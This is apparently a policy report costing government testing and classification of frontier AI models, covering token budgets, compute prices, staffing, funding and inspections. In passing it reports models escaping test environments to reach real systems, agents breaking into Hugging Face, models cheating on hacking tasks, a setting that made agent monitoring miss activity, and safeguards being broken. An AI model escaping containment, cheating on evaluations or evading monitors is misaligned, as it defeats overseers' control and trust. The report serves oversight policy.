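In July, AISI published a broader briefing, *More compute, more capability*. Its researchers raised the token limit in stages and recorded how often, how consistently and how efficiently models succeeded, and how hard a task they could complete. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) give the technical details in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models on five sets of tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge, with five attempts per task in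 each version of the test. They also reused data from two hacking tests. In one, ten models tried 71 separate tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. In the other, five models tried The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| What the institute measured | Token limits compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longest hacking task that leading models complete 80% of the time | 2.5 million and 50 million | Rises from about 2 hours to 14 hours |
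| The same measure for one recent model | 2.5 million and 50 million | Rises from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Success in software engineering | 1 million and 10 million | About 25% higher |
| Success in mathematics and academic questions | 1 million and up to 10 million | About 22% higher |
| The Last Ones | Up to 100 million | No model finishes with less than 30 million |

The hours in the table are the time a skilled person would need. If a classifier set a threshold at eight-hour tasks, today's leading models would fall well below it with the smaller limit and well above it with the larger one.

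The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve, because newer models gain more from extra computing. For models from the past year, the institute's trend in hacking ability is about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Its earlier estimate that this ability doubles every 4.7 months used the smaller limit. A 60% steeper trend would shorten that to about 2.9 months, although the two estimates cover different periods.

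AISI therefore warns that scores from low-budget tests can lead decision-makers to underestimate risk, and advises evaluators to report results across a range of budgets. It also concedes that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", a phrase MLex quoted on 3 July in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

The evidence is strongest for hacking. On the 71 tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier study of simulated attacks, found gains of up to 59% when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 100 million, with no levelling off. In the hacking tests, the test software showed the models whether they had succeeded, which helps them decide when to keep trying. This is fairly realistic, since a real attacker also knows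 whether a break-in worked.

Extra computing helps much less in some other fields. McFadyen and colleagues found that on medical questions, raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points out of 100. On one software test, almost doubling an already large limit of 16 million tokens also added 0.3 points. AISI suggests that models gain most where they can check their own work, for example by running code. The study did not test weapons-related biology, so a classifier would have to find out whether large limits are worth paying for there.

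### The cost of one test

The cost of a test comes from four numbers:

cost = tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token

Text that a model writes costs more than text it reads. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 and $50. Both companies charge much less for rereading recently processed text that they have stored, at $0.20 per million tokens for Fable 5.2 and $1 for Astra.

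Consider a short test with 600 questions, the size of the DualChem chemistry test. Suppose a model tries each question five times, reading 500 tokens and writing 4,000 each time, including its reasoning. With Fable 5.2 the cost is:

600 × 5 × (500 × $8 + 4,000 × $40) ÷ 1 million = $492

The same test costs $615 with GPT-6 Astra.

For a long test, take the institute's 71 hacking tasks, with five attempts each and 50 million tokens per attempt. That comes to 17.75 billion tokens. Most of them are cheap, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. If 97% are stored text, 2% are new text and 1% are the model's own writing, the average price per million tokens is:

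- Fable 5.2: (0.97 × $0.20) + (0.02 × $8) + (0.01 × $40) = $0.754
- GPT-6 Astra: (0.97 × $1) + (0.02 × $10) + (0.01 × $50) = $1.67

| Test | Tokens per attempt | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 questions, five attempts each | 4,500 | $492 | $615 |
| The same, with ten times the tokens | 45,000 | $4,920 | $6,150 |
| 71 hacking tasks, five attempts each | 50 million | $13,400 | $29,600 |
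| The same, with ten times the tokens | 500 million | $134,000 | $296,000 |

Without the discount for stored text, the hacking test would cost about $148,000 with Fable 5.2, 11 times as much as with the discount. The calculation leaves out small charges for storing text, the computers that the agents attack, and any second model that marks the answers.

These agent costs are upper limits, because they assume every attempt uses its full allowance. In this example, an attempt costs $38 with Fable 5.2 and $84 with Astra. AISI's March tests, which used older models, cost about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. At $10 an attempt, the 71 tasks would cost $3,550.

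AISI found that each doubling of the token limit adds roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On that pattern, spending ten times as much to raise the limit to 500 million would add about 18 points, for a success rate of 48%. That increase could move a model into a higher risk level.

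A classifier can get much of that information for less by using the largest limit only on the hardest tasks. If it gave 500 million tokens to seven of the 71 tasks, those seven would use 17.5 billion tokens, about as many as the whole test uses at the lower limit, so the bill would double instead of rising tenfold.

Several short attempts cost as much as one long attempt that uses the same number of tokens, but they can reveal different abilities. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed number of tokens among ten short attempts instead of one long one, success on difficult academic questions rose from 42% to 61%. In software engineering and mathematics, the gain was only three to six percentage points. The 61% figure counts a question as solved if any of the ten attempts is right, so it overstates how much the model would help a novice who can't tell which answer to trust.

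Future tests will probably need more tokens, because tasks that take people longer also take more tokens. The institute's briefing says that hour-long tasks need millions of tokens and week-long ones need billions. This is hard to reconcile with its own estimate that tokens rise no faster than human time. If a 20-hour attack takes 30 million tokens, a 40-hour week of work should take about 60 million. But the briefing also cites a test in which a model used up to 1 billion tokens on rebuilding software, which would take an engineer weeks. A billion tokens cost $754 with Fable 5.2 and $1,670 with Astra, so even an attempt of that size costs less than a day of an American evaluator's time.

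### Is 8% enough for computing?

The Institute for Progress sets its computing budget for the American centre at 8% of staff and overhead costs. It adds another 10% for contracts and grants, so in its $84 million plan the computing comes to:

$84 million ÷ 1.18 × 0.08 = $5.7 million

The think tank does not derive the 8% from a number of tests. One way to check it is with the two workloads estimated earlier (12 models in three risk areas, or 24 models in four). The next table is based on the assumptions that every risk area needs a test as large as the hacking one, and that staff run each test three times per model in the low case and five times in the high case, to try different tools and prompts and to check updates.

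| Yearly computing (assumed) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Full test runs | 12 × 3 × 3 = 108 | 24 × 4 × 5 = 480 |
| Price per run | $13,400 | $29,600 |
| Computing | $1.4 million | $14.2 million |
| Technical staff, at $355,000 each | 40, or $14.2 million | 190, or $67.5 million |
| Computing as a share of staff cost | 10% | 21% |
| Share if the hardest tenth of tasks get ten times the tokens | 20% | 42% |

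An allowance of 8% is therefore slightly low for a small classifier and much too low for a large one that wants to measure models' full ability. In the high case, $5.7 million would pay for only 192 runs, or two for each model in each risk area. The estimates are probably high for biology and chemistry, where much of the testing uses short questions. If those areas needed almost no agent tests, the high case would fall by about half, to $7 million, which is close to the think tank's figure.

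A fixed percentage is also a poor way to set this budget. A classifier that hired ten more lawyers would get more money for computing even if it had no more models to test. It would get nothing extra if developers released twice as many models or if useful token limits rose tenfold. Token prices are falling, but Fable 5.2's 20% cut from Fable 5.1's price pays for an attempt only 25% longer. The classifier should recalculate the budget every year with the formula and keep a reserve for models that are still improving when they reach the limit.

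### Where the computing comes from

Paying for access is the simplest way to test a model, because anyone can do it and the developer does not have to agree to a test. But safeguards on public versions can interfere with the results. Anthropic routes many questions about biology and hacking from Fable 5.2 to weaker models, so a tester could measure the wrong model. The hacking test would cost about $16,700 on Mythos 5.1, a version with limited availability and slightly higher prices. Anthropic halves the price for work submitted in batches, but this doesn't suit agents, which need each result before taking the next step.

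Paid access can also expose secret tests to the developer. Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days by default to monitor safety, although some business customers can get an exemption. A classifier that relies on secret questions would need the same exemption, or a law that bans the developer from training on its data.

Developers can instead provide free access, including to versions that the public can't buy. For tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave UK AISI versions that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. This kind of access is the best for measuring ability. But the developer can limit how many requests it accepts, and a tester that can't run enough long attempts will get a score that understates the model's ability. Free access also keeps part of the cost of testing out of the public budget, which would suddenly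 fall short if the developer started charging.

Public supercomputers can't replace either kind of access, because developers of closed models keep them on their own servers. They are useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and for research into test methods. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer, is publicly funded, according to NVIDIA's *The AI Makers*. It has about 5,400 AI chips, enough for roughly 47 million chip-hours a year if all ran constantly. Demand is much higher. *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), from the government-backed fund Sovereign AI, reports requests from start-ups for more than 67 million chip-hours in three months. UK AISI has priority access to public computing, but a classifier elsewhere might have to queue.

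A classifier with its own hardware can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, keep its questions secret, and retrain a model to remove its refusals. Such tests are becoming more important. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that UK AISI treats the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare. If one large open-weight model needs 16 chips at $50,000 each, including the equipment around them, the hardware costs $800,000, or $200,000 a year if the chips last four years. Renting 16 chips at $3 an hour costs about $35,000 a month, so buying makes sense only if the classifier uses them for at least about six months a year. Including electricity and technicians would raise that threshold.

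Governments can also share the cost of testing. UK AISI and the American centre published a joint assessment on 23 July 2026 that compared one model's hacking ability with that of leading closed models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Two bodies that agree on the tasks and token limits can split the runs, although each will probably want to repeat some of the other's.

### Credits from the firms under test

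The chipmaker Nvidia has promised to donate $250 million worth of computing to British AI safety work over five years. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) describes this as $50 million a year for university laboratories. trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) lists testing AI agents among its uses. The yearly amount is more than half of UK AISI's planned budget, but most of it may go to other organisations.

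OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged up to two-thirds of the £300 million for Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, but none of their share is cash. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, which let the lab use the company's models without paying, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The government is contributing £100 million of its own, with no stated time period (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*).

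This arrangement is defensible because the lab will use AI to detect disease threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, and its mission doesn't include grading its donors' models. It will still depend on those donors, because it can't spend OpenAI's credits on Anthropic's models or on salaries. If the lab builds its software around one company's models, it will find it hard to switch when the credits run out. The credits' stated value is also higher than what the companies give up, since running a model normally costs its developer less than the list price.

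The same arrangement would be a serious mistake for a classifier. A developer could decline to renew its credits after a bad grade, and staff would know this when grading. Even if they ignored it, a competitor with a worse grade would have an obvious complaint. UK AISI's research already has some exposure of this kind. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business as supporters of the institute's Alignment Project, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended.

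Drug companies fund most of the FDA's reviews, but they can't withhold their fees after an unwelcome decision, as AI developers could with donated credits. A law could set up a similar system for AI by requiring every developer to supply a fixed amount of computing for tests of its own models, whatever the result, and letting the evaluator decide how to use it.

A classifier can also afford to refuse donated credits. At the prices above, £100 million in Anthropic credits would pay for about 10,000 runs of the hacking test, while the high case needs 480 runs a year across all developers. Computing for the high case would cost $14.2 million, or 18% of UK AISI's planned budget. The American centre would be more tempted to accept credits, because its entire $10 million allocation would not cover that bill.

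### Isolated test facilities

During tests in 2026, several models reached real computer systems outside the test environment. Evaluators therefore have to pay for realistic networks that an agent can attack without reaching anyone else's. Hürriyet Daily News linked the pressure on governments to regulate AI partly to such security incidents, which involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Complete isolation is difficult with a closed model. The computers it attacks can sit inside the evaluator's sealed network, but the model runs on the developer's servers, so instructions and results have to travel between the two. The evaluator can limit that connection to the model's text, but removing it would require the developer to install the model inside the secure facility. Evaluators can run open-weight models inside the sealed network, which is another reason to own some hardware.

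Isolation also takes engineering work. Agents often download software or look things up online, so a test without internet access may make them seem less capable than they are. Staff have to build copies of the websites and software libraries agents normally use, keep them up to date, and check that agents can't use them to escape the test environment.

Somebody must also watch the tests, because agents can run overnight. Keeping one person on duty at all times would take 8,760 hours a year. At 1,481 productive hours per person, that requires about six people, who would cost $2.1 million a year at $355,000 each. This is more than a third of the $5.7 million that the Institute for Progress plan implies for computing. A second AI model could do much of the watching, though a person would still have to be on call to stop the test. If the model read each new piece of text once at Fable 5.2's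 price, it would add about $4,300 to the cost of a $13,400 hacking test.

Classified tests add further costs. In July, The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) reported that American agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing frontier models. Classified work normally needs its own network, staff with security clearances and a guarded room, and it can't easily share hardware with other tests. A separate set of 64 chips at $50,000 each would cost $3.2 million, or $800,000 a year over four years, excluding the building.

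A containment failure can also be expensive, even if it harms nobody. If a pause like UK AISI's in August left 20 American evaluators without useful work for six weeks, it would waste about $820,000 in staff costs, nearly 40% of the annual cost of keeping someone on watch at all times.

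## Adding up the cost of external classification

A US body that graded 18 frontier models a year would cost more than the $10 million CAISI gets. It would cost about $26 million if it reviewed the developers' evidence and repeated the most important tests. Running a full set of tests on every model would cost about $92 million. Adding inspectors inside six developers would bring the total to about $108 million.

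### The Institute for Progress plan

The Institute for Progress has published the most useful cost estimate for an American evaluator. It listed the jobs that the administration's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had given the centre, then estimated the staff, computing and contracts those jobs would require. It also spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its numbers with staffing at similar bodies, including UK AISI.

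The equipped version of the centre costs up to $84 million a year. Of this, $52 million goes on four areas of work, enough for about 149 people at $350,000 each.

| Area of work | Yearly cost | People at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
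| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total (rounded) | $52.0 million | 149 |

The think tank then adds one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, 10% for other overheads, and 18% of the new subtotal for contracts, grants and computing. With 15 to 25 support staff, the sum is:

164 to 174 people × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 = $74.5 million to $79 million

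That is $5 million to $10 million less than the published total. A larger support team would explain the gap, since $84 million is consistent with about 36 support staff, or one for every four technical staff.

The limited version costs $26 million, enough for about 57 people by the same method. It would run basic tests on new American and foreign models but do little work with industry or other countries. The administration requested a similar amount, $27 million, for fiscal 2027, but it prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

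Both versions fund testing and advice but not binding classification. Neither includes money for hearing appeals, defending grades against legal challenges from developers or inspecting developers' offices. The equipped plan also spends almost twice as much on developing tests and standards as on monitoring and running tests. A classifier would need a larger share of its staff on casework, so $84 million is a useful check on the total but not a budget it could adopt.

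### Three ways to classify, and their cost

The estimates below are for six developers and 18 models a year, midway between the 12 and 24 used earlier. Each employee costs $355,000. A classifier needs lawyers and people to run appeals, so the estimates include one support employee for every four technical staff, about the same ratio as at the NRC. Contracts add 10% to staff costs.

**Evidence review.** Each model takes 44 person-weeks, and security checks add 60 a year. One employee provides 37 working weeks, busy periods require a quarter more staff, and 20 people maintain the tests:

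(18 × 44 + 60) ÷ 37 × 1.25 + 20 = 49 technical staff

Nine test runs per model at $13,400 each cost $2.2 million a year. Hardware for testing one large open-weight model adds $200,000.

**Full testing.** The classifier runs its own tests on every model, at 150 person-weeks each. Security checks take 240 person-weeks and the permanent test team has 60 people:

(18 × 150 + 240) ÷ 37 × 1.25 + 60 = 159 technical staff

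Twenty runs per model, at $29,600 per run, cost $10.7 million in total. Facilities cost another $3.3 million, made up of $2.1 million for a round-the-clock watch, $400,000 for hardware to test two open-weight models at once, and $800,000 for a separate set of chips for classified work.

**Testing with inspectors.** Three inspectors are always at work inside each developer. At nuclear plants, each hour of direct inspection comes with about 1.3 hours of other inspection-related work. On that pattern, each developer needs 3 × 2.3 = 6.9, or about seven inspectors, and six developers need 42. The inspectors take over the security checks:

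(18 × 150) ÷ 37 × 1.25 + 60 + 42 = 193 technical staff

| Yearly cost, $ million | Evidence review | Full testing | Testing with inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 17.4 (49 people) | 56.4 (159) | 68.5 (193) |
| Support staff | 4.3 (12) | 14.2 (40) | 17.0 (48) |
| Contracts | 2.2 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| Computing | 2.2 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Test facilities | 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 26 | 92 | 108 |

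Moving from evidence review to full testing adds $66 million, and adding inspectors costs only another $16 million. A classifier could instead combine evidence review with inspectors for about $46 million, half the price of full testing. This may be the best value because inspectors could check whether the evidence a developer submits matches what happens inside the company.

The totals may be slightly high because the $355,000 already includes some administration, but they leave out the one-off cost of setting up a new body.

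### What inspectors inside a developer could find

Private evaluators have already tried something similar. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two short trials by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Changing a single setting made the software mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitoring missed it. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

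One person's time costs $355,000 for 37 working weeks, so three weeks cost about $29,000. That is an excellent price for finding a serious flaw in a safety system. But a first inspection usually finds the easiest problems, so later inspections will probably cost more for each problem they find.

The second trial was harder. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

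Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous inspection of how a developer monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models are aligned. The estimate above includes one post for each of these tasks. They also want evaluators to publish a detailed report at least once a quarter.

Developers have reasons to object to inspections. An inspector may overhear trade secrets, and a report could embarrass the company or be used as evidence in court. On-site work can be safer for trade secrets than remote testing, because the developer doesn't have to give sensitive access over the internet and can make inspectors use company devices. A waiting period before inspectors can join a competitor would also help. American law already makes some senior bank examiners wait one year before working for a bank they examined.

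The opposite danger is that inspectors become too friendly with the people they see every day. More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, access equal to that of highly privileged employees, and funding that continues when their findings are unflattering. Public inspectors would have that last protection as long as no developer could withhold its share of the money. They should still move between developers every few years.

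### Models, pay and computing

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The pay rows apply to technical staff only and keep overheads at $158,000 a person.

| Yearly total, $ million | Evidence review | Full testing | Testing with inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 26 | 92 | 108 |
| 12 models a year | 21 | 73 | 90 |
| 24 models a year | 32 | 110 | 127 |
| Average salary of $150,000 | 24 | 84 | 99 |
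| Average salary of $400,000 | 36 | 124 | 147 |
| Twice the computing | 28 | 102 | 119 |
| Ten times the computing | 46 | 188 | 204 |

Higher pay would affect the cost more than any other change a government is likely to face soon. Matching the salaries that developers typically advertise would add $32 million to the cost of full testing. Matching OpenAI's average share awards as well would add $239 million more, which no legislature is likely to approve.

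Doubling the number of models from 12 to 24 raises the cost of full testing by only about half, because the permanent test team stays the same size. A budget office can therefore plan without an accurate forecast of releases, provided it keeps a reserve for a busy year.

Computing is the least predictable item. Giving only the hardest tenth of tasks ten times as many tokens would roughly double the computing bill, which the budget could cover. If every task needed ten times as many tokens, computing would cost more than all the staff. A law requiring developers to supply the computing for tests of their own models would remove most of this risk from the public budget.

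The choice between reviewing evidence and running every test matters more than any of these likely changes. Full testing costs three and a half times as much as reviewing evidence. A government should make that choice before it debates salaries.

### Comparison with current budgets

| | Evidence review | Full testing | Testing with inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of CAISSI's $10 million | 2.6 | 9.2 | 10.8 |
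| Multiple of the $27 million requested | 1.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Multiple of UK AISI's planned $80 million | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Multiple of $100 million | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The $27 million request would barely pay for evidence review, and only if CAISSI gave up nearly everything else it does. UK AISI, by contrast, will probably have $121 million to $134 million a year with October's extra money. That would cover testing with inspectors and leave $13 million to $26 million for research. British staff cost less, so the actual amount left would be larger. Even so, the institute would have to give up most of its present research or ask for more money.

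Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, proposed $100 million a year for the centre, enough to pay for full testing, in an amendment to his bill to write the centre into law. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The House science committee then unanimously approved the bill with $20 million a year, which is less than evidence review would cost. The bill would only authorise that money, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

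Obernolte still thinks the centre will need close to $100 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported his amendment. Their case lacked an estimate of what the centre needs, so a budget based on the number of models and test runs would help it more than a comparison with the FDA.

All three totals are near the bottom of the $19 million to $1.0 billion range that nuclear and drug ratios imply. A classifier would be a small agency compared with either the nuclear or the drug regulator.

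### Taxes, fees or a levy

Testing with inspectors would cost about 32 cents a year for each person in the United States, so taxpayers could easily afford the whole bill. The administration could start without Congress. According to the Institute for Progress, CAISI's parent institute has a research account of about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible. The extra $16 million for evidence review would be about 2% of that flexible money.

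Tax funding keeps the classifier independent of developers but leaves it exposed to political pressure. CAISI has received $10 million in each of the past three fiscal years, according to FedScoop, even though the models it tests have become far more capable. A government could also punish the classifier for an unwelcome grade by cutting its next budget.

Developers could instead pay a fee for each model. For full testing, the average cost is:

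$92 million ÷ 18 models = $5.1 million per model

This is close to the FDA's $4.6 million fee for a new drug application with clinical data. But income from per-model fees would be unsteady. With only 12 models, the fees would bring in $61 million, while the classifier's costs would fall only to $73 million. Developers would also have a reason to call a new model an update to avoid the fee. The FDA and the NRC both raise most of their fee income through annual charges instead.

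An annual levy on the largest developers would be steadier. Split equally among six companies, full testing would cost each one $15.3 million, less than 0.03% of OpenAI's estimated spending in 2026. Before the 2024 election, the Commons science committee suggested a one-off or recurring industry levy to help fund regulators' AI work, Tech Monitor reported.

The weakness of a levy is that so few companies would pay it. The NRC divides its annual charge among 95 reactors, and the FDA collects fees on about 2,800 products. If one of six AI developers left the market or refused to pay, the classifier would lose a sixth of its income. Chinese developers of open-weight models might pay nothing, although their models would still need grades. If a third of the 18 models came from such companies, testing them would add about $19 million to the bill.

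A mixture would therefore work best. For full testing, it might look like this:

| Source | Share | Yearly income | Each payer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation | 20% | $18.3 million | – |
| Annual levy | 60% | $55.0 million | $9.2 million per developer |
| Fee per model | 20% | $18.3 million | $1.0 million per model |

If only 12 models arrived, income would fall by $6 million and costs by $18 million. The public share would cover most of the work on models whose developers don't pay. The law should also let the classifier keep a reserve of several months' income and, unlike the NRC, spend its fees during a government shutdown.

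There are two more lessons from the FDA. A minimum for public funding would stop the levy from gradually replacing taxes, provided the minimum rose with both workload and inflation. And developers shouldn't negotiate the classifier's deadlines in return for paying the levy, because the evidence on drugs approved just before a deadline is worrying.

Some proposals would put a private body between the government and the companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July that industry and the administration might agree on something like FINRA, a private, member-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could pay higher salaries than the civil service, but six powerful members could dominate it far more easily than thousands of stockbroking firms can dominate FINRA.

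### Money without legal powers

Many critics of the current system think access and legal power matter more than money, and they are largely right. Doubling UK AISI's budget would not make a developer hand over a model, and inspectors can't do their job if a company can refuse them entry.

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, makes the same point about Britain. It identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of agreed risk thresholds, a legal right to examine models, independent checks on developers' safety claims, and any power to halt a release. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

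Twelve days later, on 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four guardrails. One is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, wrote in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that its report had set out many of the same principles. Burnham was responding partly to a letter in which UK AISI warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

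The published guardrail does not specify who would employ the experts or who would pay them. They could work inside the developers, as in the inspector estimate, or review evidence from outside. Burnham has offered UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he asked companies to cooperate and did not announce a power to compel them. He wants a G20 agreement in 2027. Britain may need one to put inspectors inside developers, because most of the leading companies have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction.

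A government with a legal right to demand developers' safety records still needs staff to read them and lawyers to handle disputed demands. But that right could let it get useful grades from the $26 million evidence review, while a government without it might spend $92 million on testing and still see only what developers chose to show it. A legislature that can do only one thing this year should therefore pass the access law and fund evidence review.

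### Can a government hire enough people?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House science committee that the centre needs resources to attract talented people for "tours of duty".

UK AISI took about two and a half years to reach 100 technical staff, growing by roughly 40 a year. At that rate CAISSI, which has about 26, would need more than three years to reach the 159 required for full testing. If people stayed three years on average, it would then have to hire 53 a year just to replace those who left. Appropriating $92 million in the first year would therefore be a mistake, because the centre couldn't spend it well.

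Evidence review needs only 49 technical staff, which CAISSI could reach in about seven months if it hired at the British pace. It could start with evidence review, add inspectors next, and expand its own testing as it hired more engineers. A budget that rose from $26 million to $46 million and then to $92 million would fit this order.

Others doubt that so many people are necessary. UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and a single METR employee found a serious flaw at Anthropic. Small teams of excellent people are very good at finding weaknesses, but an organization that classifies models also has to judge the models that withstand the attacks, treat every developer the same and finish on time.

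The workload estimate shows how little a small team could grade. Suppose that CAISSI's 26 technical staff did nothing except evidence review. Twenty would maintain the tests, which leaves six for casework and security checks:

(6 ÷ 1.25 × 37 − 60) ÷ 44 = 2.7 models a year

Cutting the test team from 20 to 10 would raise this to about nine models, but the tests would soon fall behind the models. A small team could still do valuable work if the law required it to grade only the two or three most dangerous models each year.

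### Private auditors

The United States is moving towards private auditors. The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois has gone further, with a law that requires large developers to hire a third party for a yearly audit of compliance with their safety frameworks.

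Having developers hire private auditors costs taxpayers almost nothing, and private firms can pay market salaries. But much of the saving comes from moving the bill to developers, which a levy would also do. The auditors would still recruit from the same small pool of technical staff as the government. The larger problem is that a developer that chooses its own auditor can switch to a more lenient one.

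The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers, and charge participating companies a fee. With 20 staff, it would cost about $7 million a year, excluding what the auditors charge. The design is good, but its one serious flaw is that participation is optional, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. If the law made participation compulsory and a public body made the final decision on each grade, private auditors could do much of the evidence review.

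### Sharing the work with allies or AI

Allied institutes test many of the same models. If Britain and the United States each tested nine of the 18 and accepted the other's results, full testing would cost each country about $65 million at American prices instead of $92 million. Sharing the permanent test team would save more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, often set up with British help, and Burnham has now offered them UK AISI's expertise.

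Sharing test results between countries is legally and politically difficult. An American developer would challenge a grade based on another government's tests, and some tests use secrets that even close allies don't share. Sharing therefore suits hacking tests and open-weight models better than classified work on weapons. Each country would also need enough experts to judge the other's results.

AI could also save money. In the full testing estimate, adapting tests, drawing out a model's full ability and attacking its safeguards take 78 of the 150 person-weeks per model. If AI agents halved that time, the technical staff would fall from 159 to 136 and the yearly cost from $92 million to about $80 million, not counting the cost of the agents. If they also halved the permanent test team, the cost would fall to about $66 million.

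Savings of that size are plausible, given how much software work agents already do. They may come before a government can hire 159 people, which is another reason to build the staff in stages. But all five models that UK AISI checked for cheating on hacking tasks cheated, so people would have to check a sample of the agents' work. A classifier should also avoid using a developer's model to grade that developer or its competitors. An open-weight model on the classifier's own hardware would be safer, even if somewhat less capable.
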